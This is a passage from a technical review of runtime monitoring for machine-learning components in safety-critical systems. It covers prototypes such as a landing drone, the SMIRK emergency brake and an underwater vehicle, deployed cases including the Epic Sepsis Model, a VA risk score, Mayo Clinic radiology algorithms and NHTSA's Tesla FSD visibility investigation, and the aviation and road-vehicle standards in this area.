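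A success in such an experiment therefore supports only a narrow claim, such as that the image monitor rejects images with medium defocus blur. A failure can refute a broader claim, as the results for frosted blur refute the claim that the same monitor detects blurred images in general.

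## Prototypes: monitors tied to a safety argument in flight and simulation

In a controlled experiment, researchers count a monitor's correct and incorrect alerts. In a prototype, they also connect the monitor to a vehicle and to a claim about the vehicle's safety, so they can examine what follows from an alert. Researchers have built such prototypes around a landing drone, an emergency brake, an underwater vehicle and a detector of construction cones. They tested only the drone outside simulation, and an alert changed what the vehicle did only in the emergency brake prototype.

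### A drone that searches for people before landing

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) of a person detector meant to keep an air taxi from landing on people. The tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of people. A neural network drew a box around each person it detected in images from a downward-facing camera. The team claimed that checking the network's operating envelope in flight can improve the network's performance and support the safety of the landing.

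The envelope covered heights from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10° of vertical. From higher up, a person fills fewer pixels. Speed can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes a person's outline. The drone's own limits were wider, at 100 metres, 15 metres per second and 45°. The envelope also included geofences around parts of the airfield where the team could assume a uniform background without trees, cars or houses. No sensor on the drone measures how uniform the background is, but the drone's position is easy to check.

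Two monitors ran beside the network. The envelope monitor read the drone's sensors and calculated the drone's height above ground by subtracting the mapped terrain height from the altitude given by satellite positioning. The image monitor calculated four statistics for each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (which is low when contrast is low) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. It compared these with the values for the training images.

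Four separate limits can miss an unusual combination of values, so the team also used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the statistics vary together. Suppose entropy and edges have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 1.5. A second image, 1.5 standard deviations above average in one and 1.5 below in the other, has a distance of 6.7. Separate limits at two standard deviations would accept both images, while a limit on the distance can reject the second.

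A software switch marked the network's result as trustworthy only if both monitors accepted the image. The result and any warning appeared on a video for an operator on the ground, who could examine the picture and take over. The monitors had no connection to the autopilot. They ran on the same computer as the network, so one fault could have disabled both the monitors and the network. Certification would need independent hardware, which the team did not include in its tests.

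The drone made 12 flights in October 2022, six of them intentionally outside at least one limit on height, speed or angle. The flights produced 6,993 images. The team labelled a random sample of 587, which showed 684 mannequins.

| Images | Precision (share of reported people that were real) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the envelope | 96% | 87% |

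Torens and colleagues give no separate figures for images outside the envelope, but the recall there must have been below 51%. If half of the mannequins were in images inside the envelope, the network found only about 15% of the mannequins in the other images. If a third were inside, it found about 33% of the rest.

The results support the envelope as a whole, but not its exact limits. The planned flights inside the envelope were at 20 to 40 metres and 5 metres per second. Those that broke the height or speed limits were at 10, 15 or 80 metres, or at 15 metres per second. No flight tested the network near 50 metres or 10 metres per second. The pooled figures also don't show which limit matters most. Separate figures for each flight could have shown this.

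Even inside the envelope, the network missed about one mannequin in eight. Torens and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine the site repeatedly. This helps if the network misses different people in different frames, but someone in grey clothes on grey concrete may be hard to find in every frame.

The last flight tested the image monitor. Three layers of transparent tape over the lens simulated a blurred camera, while height, speed and angle stayed within their limits. The edge statistic never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so any threshold between these values would have detected the fault. The other three statistics barely changed. This is good evidence about one severe fault, but when Dario and colleagues applied the same four statistics to runway images, their monitor accepted most of those with medium frosted blur.

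### An emergency brake with a complete safety case

If the drone's monitors reject an image, the drone can stay safe by not landing. A car has no equally safe option when its pedestrian detector may be wrong, because both braking and not braking can cause a crash. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) faced this problem with SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes a simulated car before it hits a pedestrian. They published the software with a complete safety case for its learned component. The safety case follows the AMLAS method and contains all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

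The envelope is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team derived two further requirements from this one. The learned component must recognise pedestrians whom the car would hit within 4 seconds, and it must reject inputs that do not resemble the training data.

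SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps.

1. The radar reports an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds.
2. A neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, the out-of-distribution monitor checks the image.
4. A set of simple rules checks that the detection is physically plausible. For example, pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes with full force.

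The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs it. It should reconstruct images less accurately when they are unlike those it was trained on. If the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the monitor raises an alert and SMIRK does not brake.

The hazard analysis justifies this response. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but cannot counteract sudden braking for an object that isn't a pedestrian. The argument therefore depends on an attentive driver.

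The development team tested the network and monitor on one set of simulated images, and engineers from another company verified them on a second set showing different figures. The table counts images where the pedestrian or object is within 80 metres.

| Test | False detections: network alone | False detections: with monitor | Missed pedestrians: network alone | Missed pedestrians: with monitor |
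|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Independent verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

In the first test, the monitor removed 431 false detections and caused 20 extra misses. In the second, it removed 307 and caused 2,762, or nine for each false detection removed. All the extra misses were within 50 metres of the car.

About 92% of them (2,546) were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The network had recognised him in all but 54 of his images, but the monitor rejected many of those correct detections. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so his work clothes probably made him look unfamiliar. The operating envelope explicitly includes road workers, so he was inside it even though he was out of distribution, and the response to an alert removed his protection.

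SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it, regardless of later images. A single false alert can therefore prevent braking for the rest of an encounter. If the 2,546 rejected images of the worker came in runs of 25, they would affect about 100 of the worker's 616 simulated walks. Borg and colleagues switch the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where they found its results highly unreliable. Some of the extra misses may lie in that range, and the final system would avoid those.

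The safety case concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it needs the monitor to meet the one that limits false detections to 0.1% of images. The network alone produced them in 0.21% of images, and the monitor reduced this to 0.015%. Another requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian more than once. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses. That is within the 3% limit shown in the results table but above the 1% allowed by the written requirement. With the network alone, the figure was 0.13%, which meets the written requirement.

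The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes such as cubes and cones, and repeated them all with small random changes. SMIRK began braking for every pedestrian and never for a shape. In the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car hit two pedestrians, both of whom started within 20 metres of it. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than 6% of cases.

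Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator particularly limits the value of their non-pedestrian examples. Rejecting a floating pyramid doesn't show that the monitor would reject a deer. They also warn that object-detection scores are hard to interpret. For example, a badly placed box around a real child counts as a false detection, even though braking would be right. Their analysis excludes deliberate attacks, and they say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

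### Combining confidence in several assumptions

SMIRK's monitor gives a yes-or-no answer about one image, but a safety argument usually has several assumptions, and the developer may have only partial evidence about each. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes estimating the probability that each assumption holds and combining these estimates according to how a violation could lead to harm.

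Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles, using learned components to interpret sonar images and to steer. The team used a verification program to prove that a model of the vehicle meets its safety requirements. The proof applies to the real vehicle only if certain assumptions hold, some of which matter only in certain situations.

| Assumption | Needed when the vehicle reports an obstacle? | Needed when it reports none? |
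|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is currently in a state that the proof covers | Yes | Yes |
| It responds to commands as the model predicts | Yes | Yes |
| It measures the pipeline's distance and direction accurately enough | Yes | Yes |
| It measures the obstacle's distance accurately enough | Yes | No |
| It has not reported an obstacle that isn't there | Yes | No |
| It has not missed an obstacle | No | Yes |

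The table follows the paper's explanation rather than its printed formula, which swaps the last two assumptions. A monitor built from the formula would check for missed obstacles exactly when the vehicle has reported one.

If all the relevant assumptions hold, the proof applies and the vehicle is safe. The probability that they all hold is therefore a lower limit on the probability of safety. A low value doesn't necessarily mean danger, since the vehicle may be safe in situations the proof doesn't cover.

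If two assumptions hold with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 and are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they are dependent, the probability can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. The range widens with more assumptions. If six assumptions each hold with probability 0.9, the product is 0.53, but the true probability that all six hold can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. The assumptions are likely to be dependent here, because murky water can make the vehicle both miss an obstacle and misjudge distances.

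*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested the approach with two assumptions on a simpler version of the vehicle. One monitor tracked many possible positions and headings, and reported what share of them, weighted by likelihood, the proof covered. The other checked whether the last four observations were consistent with the model. In each of 194 simulated runs, the vehicle approached the pipeline and had to turn sharply before coming within 10 metres of it. In about a third of the runs, a fin jammed and limited the turn.

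The table shows how well the scores predicted whether the vehicle would stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. "Ranking" is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would give 0.5. The average error is the typical gap between the score and how often the vehicle was actually safe. The team divided the scores into ten bands, and the largest overestimate comes from the band where the score most exceeded that frequency.

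| Score | Ranking | Average error | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Product squared | 0.82 | 0.24 | None |
| Learned from joint data | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Multiplying the scores ranked situations only slightly better than the position monitor alone. It did more to reduce the largest overestimate, though that figure varied considerably between random splits of the data. Squaring the product removed the overestimate on average, but made the score too pessimistic overall. A method that learned how the two monitors behave together ranked situations best, but it requires data recorded from both at once.

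The combined score can predict danger only if violations usually lead to harm. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that its average error is at most the sum of three quantities: how often behaviour outside the model is safe, how often modelled behaviour that violates the assumptions is safe, and the average error in estimating whether the assumptions hold. In their runs, the vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of the cases where an assumption was violated. But they chose a scenario that required a sharp turn. On a straight stretch of pipeline, a jammed fin might do no harm, and the same drop in confidence would be a false alarm.

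The team also tried to make the monitors more cautious. This worked for the underwater vehicle, but not in a second simulation, where a car with a weak engine had to build up speed to climb a hill. There the model monitor's highest scores became more overconfident. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using the scores for early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety. The intended responses include switching to a backup controller and asking a person for help, but the experiments tested only the predictions.

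### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and Heinemann attach numbers to the claims in the assurance case itself. Their example is a neural network that finds traffic cones so that a car can recognise a construction zone. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. They express this result in subjective logic, which divides confidence in a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r successes and s failures,

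b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The test gives b = 0.9558, d = 0.0434 and u = 0.0008. The uncertainty, u, has the same formula as in *CUBICS*. It depends only on the amount of data, so it would be just as small if all the test images were unrepresentative. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the dataset.

In simulated drives, a safety performance indicator (SPI) counts a frame as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every 10 frames, the method updates the claim by adding the new successes and failures to the old ones. If there were violations, it then moves some of the belief to disbelief as a penalty.

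Suppose three of the 10 frames are violations. Without the added uncertainty, the first step lowers belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, because the 2,440 old results far outnumber the 10 new ones. The disbelief from the new frames alone is 3 / 12 = 0.25. If the penalty moves 25% of the belief to disbelief, belief falls to 0.72 and disbelief rises to 0.28. Under ordinary counting, the same fall in belief would take about 800 further failures. Belief would return to 0.80 only after about 100 windows without a violation.

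The published simulations show this pattern of a sharp fall and slow recovery. In them, some uncertainty remains after a short night drive, which indicates that the developer needs to collect more data at night. But the SPI can count missed cones only because the simulator supplies their true positions. A real car doesn't have this information, so its developer would have to label a sample of images afterwards or rely on an indirect sign of missed cones.

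The counting rule also needs correcting. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate the SPI, so belief in the claim would rise even though recall had fallen to 60%. Frames without cones also count as successes. At 10 frames per second, an hour on an empty road would add 36,000 successes, almost 15 times the number of results in the whole test. The developer should count only frames that contain cones and derive the threshold from the recall the safety case requires.

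### Whether to put a number on confidence

Instead of assigning numerical confidence, experts can look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. A defeater either refutes the claim or leaves it unchanged. UL 4600 treats a violated SPI this way, as a sign that the claim is false. On this view, reducing belief to 0.72 and carrying on is wrong, because the argument still contains a claim that the evidence has contradicted.

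Herd and Heinemann reply that a yes-or-no method can't show gradual change. It gives no direct credit for thousands of kilometres without a violation, which experts can take into account only in periodic reviews. Their reply is reasonable for early-warning SPIs, where one cone hiding another may cause a few bad frames. But if the SPI measures the failure rate that the claim limits, and the data are sufficient to show that the rate is too high, the claim is false regardless of how much belief remains in it.

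A second objection is that the belief value has no clear meaning. Before the first update, a belief of 0.956 is close to the measured recall, but after a penalty, 0.72 is neither the recall nor the probability that the claim is true. The value also depends on the window length, the threshold and the uncertainty that somebody added by hand, so two teams with the same data could report different confidence in the same claim, and a regulator couldn't tell which was right.

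Herd and Heinemann accept that their update departs from standard probability theory. They consider reacting promptly to violations more important than computing an exact probability, and argue that subjective logic makes uncertainty visible and lets an auditor trace each change in confidence back to the measurements. They also acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning and validation in real use, and that they have not yet modelled the dependence between successive windows. A hidden cone can cause violations in several windows in a row, and the method would penalise each violation as if it were new evidence.

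The most serious weakness of the cone detector study is that it did not test whether belief in the claim predicts the detector's failures. Ruchkin and colleagues compared their scores with what happened to the vehicle and found where the scores were too high. The cone detector simulations show that belief falls after violations, but the update rule guarantees this. A useful test would check whether the detector fails more often in the minutes after a low score than after a high one.

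A developer can react quickly to violations without changing the meaning of the probability. An alert can use only recent frames, while a separate estimate of the failure rate uses all the representative data and ordinary confidence limits. Denney and Pai's 2024 method also keeps standard probabilities when it revises risk estimates from operating data. Until someone validates the subjective-logic scores against outcomes, they are best used to help operators decide which claims to review first, and should not replace a measured failure rate as evidence that a claim is true.

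## Deployed systems: what happened when inputs changed

The builders of the prototypes tested them for a few days or in simulators, and chose when conditions would change. In hospitals and on public roads, learned components run for years and conditions change without notice. Studies and official records of a few such changes are detailed enough to establish which assumption failed, who noticed, how long that took and how people responded.

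### A sepsis model in the first COVID-19 wave

Hospitals widely use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program scores each patient and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused these alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

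In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They cite a letter by Finlayson and colleagues that treats the episode as a possible case of dataset shift. The table shows some of the paper's weekly figures, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
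|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were missing, but that explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14.4% of the remaining 6,634 patients, not 20.5%, so the remaining patients also triggered more alerts than before.

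Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis caused by the virus in 28.2% of COVID-positive admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals. But hospitals had built many of their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt an unsuitable response. Assumptions about the mix of patients and the staff's capacity to respond failed, but those about the model's accuracy may have held.

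Staff were also used to false alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports roughly six false alerts for every true one at its chosen threshold, and the model still missed 38% of sepsis cases. At that ratio, a 43% rise in alerts means a lot of extra checking while patients are sicker.

A simple drift test could have flagged the problem before the nurses did. A control chart flags any week whose value is more than three standard deviations from the earlier average. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, which puts the upper limit at about 10.3%. The share crossed that limit in the second week of the outbreak, so a check at the end of that week would have detected the change one to two weeks before Michigan's pause.

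A chart of the number of alerts would have been slower, because the fall in patient numbers in the early weeks hid the rise in alerts per patient. Its limit would have been about 1,047 alerts a day, and the third week, at 1,042, was just below it. The chart would have flagged the fourth week, giving no warning before the nurses complained. These calculations were made with hindsight and pool 24 hospitals; a single hospital's figures would vary more.

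An operating envelope written in 2019 as a list of diseases would not have included COVID-19. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of models from a German hospital, notes that nobody could foresee how far the data would change, so adjustment was possible only afterwards. A limit on the share of patients with an alert can be set without foreseeing what might cause that share to change.

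Preparing the response is harder. Michigan's pause relieved the nurses but also removed warnings for patients with bacterial sepsis. A higher threshold might have preserved some of those warnings, but the hospital would have needed evidence for it within days. A hospital that had tested two or three thresholds in advance would have had an alternative to switching the alerts off. Wong and colleagues conclude that health systems must be able to assess and disable such alerts quickly.

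### A risk score that always flags one patient in ten

The US Veterans Health Administration scores its patients by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The model is a logistic regression, fitted to data from 2016 and deployed in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of more than 5 million veterans a year and compared them with the patients' outcomes.

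Several offices treat the 10% of patients with the highest scores as high-risk. Of the patients in this group at the end of 2016, 18.3% died or were hospitalized within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of the group at the end of 2020. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the drift added 18,288 false positives. They found no significant drift before the pandemic.

Counting alerts would not have revealed this change, because the model flags 10% of patients by definition, however ill they are. The model was still almost as good at finding the patients at risk, since the high-risk group contained 48.4% of all admissions and deaths in the first year and 47.8% in the last. But the share of all veterans who had either outcome fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If the model had still caught 48.4% of outcomes in the last year, 14.4% of the high-risk group would have had one, so the rarer outcome accounts for nearly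 all of the decline.

Part of the reason may be that an admission depends on the hospital as well as the patient. If hospitals postponed admissions or people stayed away for fear of infection, a veteran who was just as ill as before could count as a false positive. Kolla and colleagues also found marked shifts in 19 inputs, including office visits, telehealth use and laboratory results, but refitting the model without these inputs did not reduce the drift.

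The outcomes for the last group were complete in March 2021, but the researchers began their analysis in January 2023 and published it in August 2025. A drift test on the inputs could have raised an alert during 2020, because the health service calculates scores every week and most of the shifts happened between 2019 and 2020.

Someone would then have had to find out which claims the change affected. The high-risk group still contained almost half of all admissions and deaths, but the claim that about 18% of the group would be admitted or die no longer held. The health service's measure of how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care also became less reliable, because fewer people in the group were truly at high risk.

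### Alerts that worked at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed itself, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. The team began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024.

Software sends technical staff a daily email about failures. Each week, the team checks control charts of how often each algorithm ran and compares scanner settings and patient characteristics with those in the development data. A new scanner model or a value outside the previous range triggers an alert. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm with its users.

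The weekly counts showed two complete stoppages. In one, an algorithm for tractography, which traces nerve fibres in brain scans, went from its usual 29 or so runs a week to zero. The team learned from the scanner operators that someone had changed the text label on the relevant scans, so the routing software no longer sent them to the algorithm. Staff ran the algorithm on request until the team corrected the routing rules.

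The second algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped receiving scans after a change to the clinic's technical systems. The team learned that another model in use could do the same job, so they retired this one. In both cases, the failed assumption was that suitable scans would reach the model. A safety case can state this assumption and use the weekly run count to check it.

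One alarm went off because radiologists appeared to be using the results of a body-composition algorithm far more than usual. The cause was one new user, who wanted the results of a kidney-stone algorithm and clicked on the wrong entries as well. The alarm did not indicate drift, but it was still useful because these clicks can put results into a patient's record. The team explained the mistake to the user and improved its training material.

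A count of zero is a good signal only for an algorithm that runs often. If runs are independent and average 29 a week, an empty week almost never happens by chance. One of the clinic's algorithms averages three runs a week, so about one week in 20 would be empty, causing two or three false alarms a year. The body-composition algorithm runs so often, about 8,158 times a week, that the loss of a scanner supplying 100 of those scans would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A separate count for each scanner would make the loss visible.

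The weekly check also determines how long detection takes. If an algorithm stops midweek, the first full week without runs ends between one and two weeks later. That delay may be acceptable where people can do the work themselves, because the patient still gets the result. When an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed, specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case, compared with 19 minutes with its help.

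Run counts do not measure whether the results are right. The team has better evidence of this than most operators, because specialists correct the outlines drawn by several of the algorithms as part of their ordinary work, and the clinic keeps the corrected versions for three of them. The team can compare the algorithms' outlines with these corrected versions. However, a specialist who starts from the algorithm's outline may leave small errors in place, so the comparison could make the algorithm look more accurate than it is.

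### Tesla's camera monitor in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver supervises. It detects the road ahead using only cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a monitor meant to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating this monitor since October 2024. Its March 2026 summary of the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead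 or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, the regulator still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA has not concluded that these concerns amount to a defect in the cars. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the second stage of its investigations. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and six more incidents. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis. The case appears to have remained open in December 2026, with no recall announced.

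In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for most of the information an assurance case would need to include about the monitor.

| Part of the argument | Information requested |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
| Gaps in monitoring | Conditions that the system cannot recognise |
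| Detection delay | Time from an obstruction coming into view to its recognition, and from detection to the driver's alert |
| Error rates | Numbers of correct and false alarms, correct and missed detections, and the thresholds used |
| Response | Time from the alert to disengagement, and any braking or steering by the car |

A manufacturer with an up-to-date assurance case could have copied many of the answers from it. Tesla's reply was due by 12 August 2026.

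The letter also asks Tesla whether certain public statements are accurate, including the company's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and chief executive Elon Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions". An envelope of "all conditions" excludes nothing, so no monitor could detect that the car had left it. A driver who believes such a statement also has less reason to pay closer attention in fog.

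The form of the alert also matters. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who overlooks the silent yellow warning will respond too late, even if the monitor has detected the problem. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the warning and whether it studied the effect on drivers. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility, which can cause unnecessary braking, and whether this led to more missed detections.

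A stated envelope with an alert would have helped only if the alert came early enough. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs 3 seconds to take over and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared would travel about 92 metres before braking and 67 metres while braking, or 159 metres in all. If dust has reduced the cameras' range to 100 metres, a warning triggered by a stationary vehicle ahead comes too late, even if the software responds instantly. The monitor has to react to the dust itself. The car could also slow down without waiting for the driver. Below about 79 km/h, the same driver could stop within 100 metres.

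Slowing the car automatically would also protect drivers who aren't watching the road. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car in California. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has shown that poor visibility played a part. But if his account is right, an on-screen warning could not have been an adequate fallback.

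### Cases that nobody reports

Two of these problems were noticed because nurses complained or cars crashed. A shift that harms a few patients in each of many hospitals may never be studied, and an operator who prevents harm has little reason to publish an account of it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) finds only a small number of recent reports on monitoring systems in operational use. Readers can therefore learn from the published cases how a data assumption fails, but can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

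The driving records also have gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, which the regulator believes could have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from federal crash records, which are partly blacked out.

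The nine crashes also can't be converted into a crash rate without the distance driven. The monthly mileage in each driving mode, requested in the July letter, would allow a rate for FSD as a whole. A rate for poor visibility requires the distance driven in fog, dust and glare, and a monitor that fails to detect these conditions will undercount that distance.

### Right answers that arrive late or never

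The veterans' score predicts events over 90 days, so any check on its accuracy runs at least three months behind. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) describes the resulting choice between monitoring inputs or outputs, which may miss changes that matter to patients, and monitoring outcomes, which requires correct labels that a hospital may not have.

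Automating a task can remove the human judgments needed to check the software. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals check radiology reports partly by auditing discrepancies between readers, which is impossible if no radiologist reads the image. Reports of harm are not enough, because people report few of the problems that medical devices cause. The paper suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

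Radiologists have to reread a large selection of X-rays if the software's mistakes are rare. If it wrongly calls one X-ray in 500 normal, they would have to reread about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. They would need to reread several times as many to detect that the rate had doubled. The hospital should base the number of rereadings on the error rate in its safety claim.

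### When the response changes the outcome

A hospital can record a correct alert as false when staff act on it and prevent the deterioration it predicted. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 15 of those deteriorations. If the hospital counts an alert as correct only when the patient deteriorates, it will record 25 correct alerts instead of 40.

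If the staff tire of the alerts and stop responding, all 40 patients deteriorate, and the measured share of correct alerts rises from 25% to 40%. A monitor that tracks this share would show an improvement even though the alerts no longer helped anyone. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. It also warns that monitoring only a model's discrimination may miss changes in workload and delays.

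The error can also go the other way. If the records count a patient as septic only when a clinician has ordered certain tests and antibiotics, an alert that prompts those orders is more likely to be counted as correct. A model retrained on either kind of record would learn the error. In the first example, it would learn that the 15 patients whom the staff saved were never in danger.

Hospitals can record what staff did after each alert, but comparing treated with untreated patients is biased if staff treat those who look sickest. Randomly withholding alerts for some patients would remove this bias, but few hospitals could justify doing so once they believe the alerts save lives. Before a model goes into use, a hospital can calculate its scores without showing them to anyone and compare them with outcomes that the alerts have not influenced, though the result becomes less relevant as patients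 and treatments change. A hospital can also make this comparison while alerts are paused, but Michigan paused its alerts while the pandemic was changing its mix of patients.

Drivers alter the record in a similar way. If FSD fails to detect a stationary vehicle in fog and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report. A manufacturer could use the number of driver takeovers in poor visibility as a leading safety performance indicator (SPI). Some drivers will take over only out of caution, so the manufacturer would have to review a sample of recordings to estimate how often the system had missed something.

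## Standards and surveys: what is required and what developers do

The industry and country determine whether a developer must have answers ready to questions like those NHTSA put to Tesla. Official texts and standards differ in their requirements for the operating envelope, input checks during operation and the response when a check fails, and many of them are not binding on anyone as of December 2026.

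### Which texts are binding

EASA's 2024 concept paper contains the most detailed requirements, but EASA says it is not definitive guidance. The agency can apply it to a particular aircraft by citing it in a certification review item, a document that sets out what the agency expects in that project. In airborne equipment, EASA will at first accept learned components only at the three lowest of the five criticality levels.

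EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of the paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. The new issue adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and "advanced automation". In advanced automation, the person in charge may be remote or absent, so an alert that relies on a pilot taking over would not work if there is no pilot.

Formal rules are further behind. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a flight school's head of training lists the operational domain and risk assessment among the proposal's main subjects. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation. A September 2026 conference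 paper by EASA lists only the first proposal, so the specifications appear to be some way from becoming binding.

Companies, authorities and universities are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE International in the US calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE in Europe calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026. The standard will be voluntary, but EASA intends to draw on it when completing its list of accepted ways to meet the agency's objectives, so following it may become the easiest route to approval.

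For road vehicles, the third edition of UL 4600 was published in March 2023 and ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence, in December 2024. Both are voluntary. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, which is binding, requires the manufacturer to describe the operational design domain. It also requires the vehicle to reach a safe state, for instance by stopping, when it can't continue within that domain.

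The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly issues recommendations, and manufacturers may take other approaches. A manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device has more legal force once it is authorised. A statute has allowed these plans since 2022. A change that follows the authorised plan needs no new authorisation, but one that departs from it generally does.

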